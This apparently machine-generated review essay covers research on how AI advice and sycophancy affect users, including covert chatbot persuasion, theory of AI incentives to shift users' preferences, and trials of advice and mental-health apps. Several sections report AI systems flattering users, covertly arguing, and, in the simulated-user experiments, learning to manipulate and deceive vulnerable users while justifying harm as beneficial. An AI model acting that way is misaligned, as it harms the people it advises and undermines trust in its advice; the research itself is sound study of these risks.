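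The ratings have other weaknesses. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and they rated whole conversations, so we do not know how they would have rated a different reply. Among rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk grew between late 2024 and late 2025. It also grew among conversations about relationships and other high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot be the whole explanation. But the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

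### Being told that one is right

An experiment can settle some questions that ratings cannot, because the researchers decide which reply each person gets. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the study in *Science* that found chatbots much more likely than people to say that someone was in the right.

They first compared 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with human judgements on three sets of text:

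- **Requests for advice.** People who answered 3,027 general questions endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher on average.
- **Quarrels on Reddit.** In 2,000 posts to a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had ruled that the writer did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- **Harmful plans.** In 6,560 statements about things like forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

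The study's headline figure of 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47. The percentages exclude replies that took no clear side. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next.

The three experiments tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they chatted with a model about a real quarrel of their own. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to put things right, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who got an approving reply.

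| | Imagined quarrel, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varying source (801) | Real quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

These ratings did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, or on whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written it. The effect was smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Even so, eight rounds of chat moved people's judgement of themselves by one point. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

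People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the approving model more, and in the live chats were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Some described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". These findings don't show whether a developer who trains on such ratings ends up with a model that changes its users' preferences.

The main weakness is that every reply either approved or disapproved, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because approval made people stubborn and how much because disapproval made them contrite. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies but found that people often took them for approval.

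The researchers also measured people's judgements about one quarrel and their intentions about what to do next, straight after the conversation. People can become surer they were right without changing what they value. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so their readers may have overlooked it. If a friend had reminded them of it an hour later, some might have apologised after all.

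### Eight weeks of covert argument

In Cheng's experiments, a model agreed with people. A self-confirming adviser may instead talk them out of something, so it matters how well a chatbot can change people's minds when it disagrees with them. The best test of this in ordinary use so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

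Researchers built their own chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about the economy. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

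Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the payment had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert argument would have changed it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

The covert campaign failed partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject.

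But the people who did hear the chatbot's argument hardly changed their minds either. The researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among those who heard it because of the experiment. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded. It was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the survey, though these people may have differed in other ways.

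The campaign also made people in the covert group slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A developer who kept whichever version earned the most approval would have dropped the version this group used.

If covert arguments about basic income work so poorly, the pictures of village greens that the adviser slips into its answers about tax and recipes probably do too. However, pictures are harder to notice and to argue with.

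The experiment is much less reassuring about ordinary advice. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade people, but someone who asks whether to take a job is inviting persuasion, or at least a recommendation with reasons. Their conversation resembles the open one, which moved opinions ten times as far as the covert one. But the researchers paid people to discuss basic income, and most people have thought far less about it than about their own careers, so their opinions on it may be easier to change.

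The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, so we do not know how long it lasted. There is a hint in a side experiment they ran before the main study, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It praised social media to some and gave others a balanced account. The praise improved opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, about 60% of the original effect.

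### Whether anyone's values changed

All of these studies found that people's answers can change, but the studies differ in what the researchers asked about and how long they waited.

| Study | What changed or might have changed | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sharot, Fleming and colleagues | Taste in holidays | About three years |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions people accepted as their own | Same session |
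| Strandberg and colleagues | Political opinions | One week |
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Ratings and prices for songs, jokes and television | Mostly the same session |
| Sharma and colleagues | Beliefs, value judgements and actions, as they appear in transcripts | Same conversation |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgement of a quarrel, intention to make amends | Same session |
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Opinion on one policy | End of the eight weeks |
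| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Opinion of social media | Three weeks |

Of the studies with the longest follow-up, only the one about holidays clearly measured what people liked, and it did not involve advice. Opinions about basic income depend on both values and beliefs. People may come to support the payment because they care more about the poor or because they have learned that it would cost less than they thought, and the survey did not record which. The moral survey came closest to measuring values, but people who accepted a reversed statement on a clipboard may not have changed their values.

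We would want to know how much weight Mira gives to standing, quiet and company before she asks the adviser, and again a year later. None of these studies measured how people weigh such things in their own lives. The British trial that followed people after an AI had given them personal advice measured their well-being instead.

The experiments also provide little evidence about advice that changes people by leading them into a new life. Most of them tested conversations, predictions or choosing alone, and participants in the holiday experiment did not have to go on the holiday. The changes were usually well under one standard deviation.

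## Would an AI trained on people's approval learn to change their preferences?

Even small shifts in what people want could add up if an AI earned higher ratings by causing them. Whether an AI would earn higher ratings this way depends on how developers use approval in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it on examples of good replies. They then give it prompts, score its replies, and adjust it to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this last stage reinforcement learning and call the scores rewards. OpenAI bases the rewards on several criteria, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

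People supply some of the scores. In the usual method, paid raters compare replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A preference model learns to predict their choices and can then score far more replies than the raters could read. Developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free.

Suppose a developer asks Mira to rate the advice to take the promotion. If she answers straight away, she hasn't yet acted on the advice, so only the conversation can have changed the preferences she judges it by. After a year, she knows much more about the job, but the year has also changed what she wants from a job. The developer has good reason to prefer the later rating because it is better informed, but can't tell from it whether the AI learned what Mira wanted or steered her towards wanting something else.

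### When the AI can change the person who scores it

Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. At each step in the paper's model, the AI acts, and a person scores the action using their current scoring rule, called a reward function. The action may then change the situation, the reward function or both. The reward function depends on anything in the person's mind that affects the score, including beliefs and emotions, so it can change even when their preferences don't.

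Carroll and colleagues decide whether an AI has influenced someone by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at every step (a no-advice baseline). The AI influences the person if it changes how likely their reward function is to develop in one way rather than another. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every way of getting the highest score involves influencing the person.

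Suppose Mira would toss a coin between the promotion and the town if she had no adviser, and the objective is her rating a year later. An adviser that always recommended the promotion would influence her, because she would be certain to end up with the values that city life gives her. But an adviser that tossed the coin for her would also score 8 and would leave the odds unchanged, so the objective creates no incentive to influence her. If she could also choose the third life, which she rates 4 today but would come to rate 9, any adviser with the highest score would have to recommend it, so the incentive would exist.

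The definition includes side effects, so an adviser could respond to this incentive without any plan to change Mira.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one 100. As long as he keeps his original views, he gives the AI 10 for each step in which it does nothing. The table shows the total score over one, two and three steps.

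| Steps | AI does nothing | AI shows theories, Bob scores each as he sees it | AI shows theories, Bob scores them all at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

If Bob scores each step as it happens, influencing his preferences benefits the AI from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems work roughly like this when developers train them to maximize clicks over time.

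If Bob scores everything at the end, influencing him raises the AI's score from the first step, because his preferences have changed by then and he no longer gives the −100 he would have given before. A rating collected a year after someone followed advice belongs in this last column. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback partly belongs there too, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

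Some critics reply that if Bob minds so much about becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have given the first theory a lower score, such as minus a million. But the later Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, and neither would have any reason to stop. Others accept the result and say that Bob gains more than he loses. They have to assume that 100 points from the earlier Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the later Bob, which many philosophers and economists would dispute. A developer who trains an AI on the total score makes the same assumption, perhaps without noticing.

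The incentive does not show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers, in which Diana is lying on her couch, tired, and does not want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise. After it urges her anyway, she has more energy and wants it to keep urging her, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of this trainer, though some would call it meddlesome.

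So we cannot tell a good influence from a bad one by the numbers alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), an early call for research on how AI affects what people want, suggests also asking people how they want their preferences to be formed. Diana might welcome an AI that gets her off the couch, while Bob might never agree to one that converts him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such wishes directly.

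### Counting more of the future

The strength of the incentive depends on the horizon, the number of future steps whose scores count in training. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case in which a person has one of two reward functions, the AI can change the first into the second but not back, and nothing happens by chance. If the AI can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then with a long enough horizon every policy with the highest total score will change the person. Making the change may lower the AI's score at first, but that loss happens only once, and the AI gains a little at every later step.

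Bob does not quite fit the theorem, because he returns to his old views whenever the AI does nothing. Tomas, the divorced client, fits better. Suppose that without his adviser he would ring his old friends and rate each month 7. If the adviser discourages him, he misses them and rates the first three months 2. After that he no longer wants company, and rates each month 8. Over one year, the adviser gets 78 points if it discourages him and 84 if it leaves him alone. Over two years, the totals are 174 and 168. The adviser has an incentive to isolate him only if its ratings are added up over at least nineteen months.

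A developer could remove that incentive by counting only the first year. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to bring about. For these reasons, some researchers have recommended training AI systems only on immediate results.

But when influence is rewarded immediately, a short horizon can hide the harm it does later. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A recommender that counts only today's clicks will show the headline, but it might learn not to if it also counted clicks over the following weeks. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Flattery may work the same way if people enjoy it at first and later regret acting on it.

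A developer who lengthens the horizon to discourage flattery may therefore give the AI an incentive to isolate Tomas. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is sure to remove every incentive for influence.

### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues also give an example of life advice. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger.

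Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise its users' future satisfaction. Users like Alice are dissatisfied when it keeps urging them to eat well and more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health, so training favours soothing. Alice comes to eat fast food without guilt and is sincerely pleased with her assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

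If the assistant has convinced her that burgers are harmless, her approval rests on a false belief. If she knows the risks as well as before but has stopped caring about them, the advice is self-confirming. The assistant's satisfaction score would be the same in both cases, so training on it would not favour one over the other.

Alice is easier to protect than Mira. She stated in advance what she wanted and which later requests to ignore, so anyone who reads the record can see when a later request conflicts with her instructions. Mira asked an open question and gave no earlier instruction that the advice could violate. Even for Alice, somebody must decide which of her two wishes to follow, and Carroll and colleagues find flaws in all eight rules they compare.

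### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the replies the users approved of and away from those they didn't.

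One of their four settings resembles life advice. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then made a decision and kept rating the conversation. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead would enjoy it, which could raise their later ratings. As training went on, the model led many more users to make the harmful choice.

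The advice in this setting leads to an experience that raises the adviser's score, just as it does for Mira. But the researchers wrote the enjoyable experience into the simulation, and they call the setting unrealistic. The result shows that training can exploit a link between the advice and the adviser's score when one exists. It does not show how often such links occur in real decisions. The simulated users also had no lives in which their values could change.

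In another setting, users described personal problems as they might to a therapist. Even when the researchers made only 2% of them likely to approve of harmful encouragement, the trained model gave it to those users and behaved properly with the vast majority of the others. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily have missed the harmful behaviour.

Safeguards only partly helped. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but in some settings the model learned less obvious kinds of harm instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found no change. When the researchers had one model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. In its reasoning, it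 was also quite often willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare.

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but harm was not much greater than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment is not a fair test of the theorem about long horizons.

All of this concerns small models from 2024, although the researchers found similar behaviour in several sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Later work still uses simulated people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studied models competing for simulated audiences, raises the possibility that such models will shape the preferences by which people judge them. It also calls for tests with feedback from real people, who know things from outside the conversation and can penalise a model for making things up.

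### The GPT-4o update

An accidental test with real users had already taken place. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because of the users' reactions.

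This is good evidence that users' approval can push a deployed chatbot in a direction its developer did not want, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would learn to change users' preferences. OpenAI describes a model that told people what they already wanted to hear, and gives no sign that the model changed what they wanted or was rewarded for doing so. The company also caught the problem within days, which would have been much harder if users' own standards had changed.

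OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should reduce flattery if people later regret the decisions flattery encourages. It would not help Mira, who will be equally satisfied a year after either choice, and it could favour the version that sends her to the third life.

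### Raters who do not live with the advice

The most obvious reason for doubt is that developers do not yet train chatbots this way. A paid rater who compares two replies to Mira does not take the promotion or move to the town, so the rater chooses without living through the year that changes Mira's standard. Training therefore cannot favour a reply for causing that change. The model also usually has no information about the rater, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share, not those of one person.

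In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) complain that the industry still trains AI on people's choices between replies in a single session. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) also objects that current methods ignore how people's preferences may deteriorate over time.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots have already learned to recommend whichever life people will come to love. It is less reassuring about what happens within a conversation, because a rater reads a reply before judging it and may be persuaded by it.

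Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model rewards replies that take over a user's judgement. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such replies. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. The share of picked replies that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had favoured such replies.

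So this preference model neither favored nor discouraged such conversations, although users' thumbs ratings favored them. The classifier that sorted the replies was inconsistent, and the result concerns one reply at a time. Sharma and colleagues add that developers now train models on much besides human ratings, including material generated from written principles. None of these studies shows that a deployed chatbot has learned to change what its users want.

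Training methods are changing, however. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes small assistants trained over whole conversations, with the simulated user's own satisfaction as the reward at each turn. They did better on a standard test than assistants trained on a separate model's scores. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) trains a recommender system on a stand-in for whether users will come back. An adviser would score well on that measure with Tomas, who comes back every evening because he has nobody else to talk to.

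Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a version of their chatbots that serves people's long-term well-being, for users who choose it. Developers would ask those users, days or weeks later, how things had turned out. They would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot and later, if the measures proved sound, to train it. One option is to compare whole conversations and favour those that people regret less. This would penalise a chatbot that had reassured someone for months about a partner who was plainly losing interest. But Mira would regret neither of her choices, and Tomas has no regrets by the end.

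They also suggest measuring users' progress towards their goals and the accuracy of their beliefs. It is hard to inflate the measure of accuracy by changing someone's values, but easier to inflate the measure of progress, since the person can adopt goals that they have already nearly reached. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours chatbots that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's preferences.

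Delayed ratings are difficult to learn from because it is hard to tell which of a hundred conversations led to a single rating. Anderson and colleagues see this as one reason developers rely on immediate approval. But a developer who compares whole versions of an adviser does not need to know which conversation mattered. Suppose one version recommends the promotion to everyone like Mira and another recommends the third life, and a year later their clients' ratings average 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 2. With 63 clients on each version, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. OpenAI already compares versions by users' ratings and patterns of use before a release, though it has not described waiting nearly that long.

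### Influence without a reward

A chatbot might also shift people's preferences when nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps a picture of its user's values and acts on it. The assistant updates the picture as it learns about the user, while the user's values drift towards the picture because they rely on the assistant every day. If V is the user's values and M is the assistant's picture of them, then leaving out all other influences, each step changes them by

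*change in M = λ(V − M)*

*change in V = α(M − V)*

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it pulls.

Suppose Mira gives quiet 50% of the weight in her decisions, but her assistant has wrongly recorded 80%. If λ is 0.2 and α is 0.1, then after one step the record falls to 74% and her weight rises to 53%. The two eventually meet at 60%. If the assistant learned twice as fast (λ = 0.4), they would meet at 56%.

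The full model also includes friends, experience and chance, which can move Mira's preferences away from the assistant's picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues find that the main danger is an assistant that adapts too slowly and holds people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. They assume that the assistant pulls people's preferences toward its picture of them, although they cite an experiment in which participants' opinions shifted after writing with an opinionated language model. If this pull exists, a developer who asked Mira how much she cares about quiet would find the assistant's record accurate.

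## Does following an AI's personal advice make people better off?

An AI adviser may fail to help people even if it has never learned to change their preferences. Researchers can test whether advice helps by giving it to people chosen at random and comparing how they fare with how others do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran such a trial in July 2025 with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

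### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

Participants first filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being. They then chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it, such as whether they thought they had picked the wrong career. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, the chatbot helped them with a personal problem on that topic. In the ninth, they talked about a hobby or interest.

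The eight advice versions covered every combination of three choices about the chatbot's instructions: whether to stress safety, whether to ask for advice specific enough to act on, and whether to include the participant's personal details.

The hobby group served as a comparison because people often feel better after any pleasant conversation. If both groups improved equally, there would be no evidence that advice on personal problems had any added benefit. The hobby chatbot had no instructions to give advice, but it made many suggestions anyway.

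All participants repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them returned to complete the questionnaires again and report whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no detectable difference. People were not much warier when more was at stake. They followed over 60% of the advice that an automatic classifier rated as high-stakes because of how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was.

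The researchers measured well-being with a single score that combined 90 questions on topics such as depression, anxiety, sleep, mood and social life. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because talking about a problem such as back pain for twenty minutes is less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

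By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above it. Any extra benefit from advice on personal problems over a chat about hobbies was therefore probably tiny. People whose chatbot had their personal details scored 0.05 higher than those whose chatbot did not, but this only brought them level with the hobby group.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose answers had moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. The share was roughly 6% to 8% in every group.

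### What a survey of followers would have shown

If a developer had run only the advice versions and then surveyed its clients, it could truthfully have announced results that would convince most readers the advice worked. Three quarters of the clients acted on the advice. When asked whether it had made them feel better, those who followed it gave answers one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not. Their well-being also improved more.

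The hobby group shows why they would be wrong to do so. The table gives the difference between people who followed the chatbot's suggestions and those who did not.

| Followers compared with non-followers | Advice on a personal problem | Suggestions about hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the advice (five-point scale) | +1.00 | +0.98 |
| Change in well-being straight after the conversation | +0.05 | +0.13 |
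| Change in well-being at follow-up | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The same developer could have written an equally glowing announcement about suggestions for board games.

One explanation is that people who followed the advice already differed from those who didn't. Suppose three quarters of users are having a good month. They have the energy to try what the chatbot suggests, and they would have felt better anyway. The rest are having a bad month and try nothing. Even useless advice would then seem to help those who followed it. Luettgau and colleagues warn of this possibility. They add that people who say they followed the advice may also report feeling better because they think the researchers expect them to.

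The middle row of the table supports this explanation. By the end of the conversation, before followers had done anything the chatbot suggested, their well-being had already improved more than non-followers'. This early difference was almost half of the difference at follow-up in the advice groups, and about three quarters in the hobby group. Acting on the advice cannot have caused it, but a pleasant or encouraging conversation might have, and might also have made people more likely to act.

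The ratings are harder to interpret because the question was "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Someone who had followed no advice had no clear way to answer, so a low rating may just mean that the person followed none.

Following the advice may still have made people better off. Someone who joins a running club because a chatbot suggested it may well be happier for it, whether the conversation was about health or hobbies. The overall comparison between the groups can't rule out such a benefit, because the share of followers was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups. If following advice raised well-being by 0.11, the extra followers would have raised the average by 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is too little for this trial to detect.

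Mira's approval was poor evidence because her standard had changed, but the followers' approval would be poor evidence even if theirs had not.

### What the trial could not test

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice from the chatbot did no more for well-being than casual conversation. By the follow-up, average well-being was roughly back where it started, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had a lasting effect. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the researchers could not test whether advice was better than nothing, and well-being might have fallen without the conversations.

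Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge advice about a career. Someone the chatbot persuaded to retrain as a nurse would barely have had time to apply for a course. Mira's standard changes over a year in a new job, so for people like her, the follow-up came before most of the change could happen.

Nobody checked whether participants had really done what they said. The trial is also weak evidence of how much harm an ordinary chatbot might do, because a second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without the screening, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may give better advice or be more persuasive.

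The questionnaires measured well-being reasonably well by a hedonist's standard, since many of the questions were about how people felt. None were about what people cared about, so the trial would have missed a preference shift that left mood and sleep unchanged. Preferences can shift quickly, at least about whom to confide in. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI about an emotional experience for five minutes made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human.

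### Asking for advice again and again

Two later trials tested repeated conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had their answers to a long survey, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had no information about them.

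After the first conversation, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalised versions, whereas personal details had made people in the UK trial slightly more likely to follow advice. The version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The studies also measured different things. Google DeepMind's researchers asked people how receptive they were straight after each conversation, while the UK researchers asked weeks later what people had done.

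As the days passed, people in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's relationships had improved, so these changes don't show whether the advice helped, though a developer could easily read them as a sign that it did.

A longer trial did measure something close to that. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, most of whom had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. One version affirmed people's views, another was neutral and a third challenged them.

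People found the affirming version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and intended more strongly to follow its advice. Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers found no difference in how the three versions affected general mood.

This is a small effect on a secondary measure, but it shows that approval of an adviser can rise while satisfaction with the rest of life falls. It is also unclear whether the affirming group's social lives got worse, since they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI that always seems to understand may lead people to expect more of friends and family. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only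 0.13 points in the affirming group.

If that explanation is right, the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged their friends, making the friends they already had seem worse. Mira's standard also changed, but in favour of the life she had chosen.

### Better than what?

Whether an AI looks helpful can also depend on what researchers compare it with. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked working adults to set three career goals for the coming month. Some just typed in their goals, some first answered written questions about their career and priorities, and some first discussed those questions with a coach running on Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, all the participants rated their progress from 1 to 7.

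| Help with setting goals | Average progress |
|---|---|
| None | 3.02 |
| Written questions | 3.34 |
| AI coach | 3.45 |

People who used the AI coach did 0.43 points better than those who got no help, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. They did only 0.11 points better than people given the written questions, which could easily be due to chance. Without that second comparison, the researchers might have credited the AI with a benefit that people could mostly have got from a form. Users were much more likely to recommend the coach than the form at first, but two weeks later there was no clear difference.

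The greater progress does not seem to come from choosing easier goals, as the three groups rated their goals as about equally difficult. However, the final analysis included only 323 of the 517 people who entered the trial, and they estimated their own progress.

The lack of an alternative treatment is a bigger problem in another trial, which had a more impressive result. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that helped people question beliefs such as "I'll never find love again". They randomly assigned 254 adults to either one chatbot session of about 20 minutes or surveys alone. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among those who used the chatbot and by 3.7 among the others.

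Some of that advantage may have come from having any sympathetic conversation, or from expecting the chatbot to help. About a third of the participants had also dropped out by then. After a month the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the people without a chatbot had largely caught up. Feeling less miserable for a month could still be a benefit, even if everyone recovers in the end.

### Apps built to improve well-being

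The UK trial tested a general chatbot on ordinary adults. Two longer trials tested mental health apps that combine an AI chatbot with exercises and mood tracking. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues studied Flourish, an app for building well-being before people become ill (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez studied Mindsurf, which teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits (*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, 2026).

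| | Flourish | Mindsurf |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 American students | 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress |
| Length | Six weeks | Six months |
| Comparison group | Students without the app | Women who got the app after six months |
| Positive mood or well-being | Higher | Higher |
| Depression and anxiety | No clear change | Lower |
| Other results | Less loneliness, more resilience | Better sleep, less missed work |

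The gains from Flourish were small. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that students may have reported feeling better because they had an app that was supposed to help. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

The evidence for Mindsurf is stronger. Across the six months, it improved an overall measure of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which Angelucci and colleagues describe as comparable to the effects of psychotherapy. Economists and mental health experts had predicted less than half that improvement. Severe depression became about a quarter less common. Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed 16% fewer days of work.

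The researchers also tested whether the women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They told a random subset what the study was expected to find, and this did not increase the app's apparent effect. But most of the outcomes were self-reported. And because the comparison group had no other app or conversation, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much from the exercises or from having support.

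The benefits of Mindsurf lasted even though use of the app fell sharply. Of the women offered it, 82% used it in the first week but only 10% in the last. After three months, the researchers extended access for a random half of them. These women used the app 39% more in total than the other half but were no better off. Many of the women seem to have learned techniques they could practise without the app.

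A developer who judged advisers by whether users came back would therefore have counted Mindsurf as a failure and Tomas's adviser as a success. Unlike Tomas's adviser, Mindsurf also did not replace human help. Women with access to it were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, although the extra therapy explained little of their improvement.

Mindsurf may have helped where GPT-4o did not because its users were in distress and had more room to improve, or because they had months to use it. A benefit was also easier to show because the women in the comparison group had no chatbot. Nobody has run a trial to separate these explanations by giving some of these women a chatbot that talks about hobbies instead of Mindsurf.

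The women had answered advertisements about emotional well-being, so they presumably wanted to feel less anxious and depressed before they opened the app. When they reported feeling better, they were judging the app by a standard they already held. Unlike Mira's adviser, Mindsurf did not have to tell them which job to take or where to live.

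## What would show that advice had improved a life?

A randomised trial is not enough to show that advice improved people's lives if the adviser may also have changed what they want. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so any later difference in how they rate their lives must come from the advice. But a rating depends on both the life and the standard the person judges it by, and the advice may have changed both.

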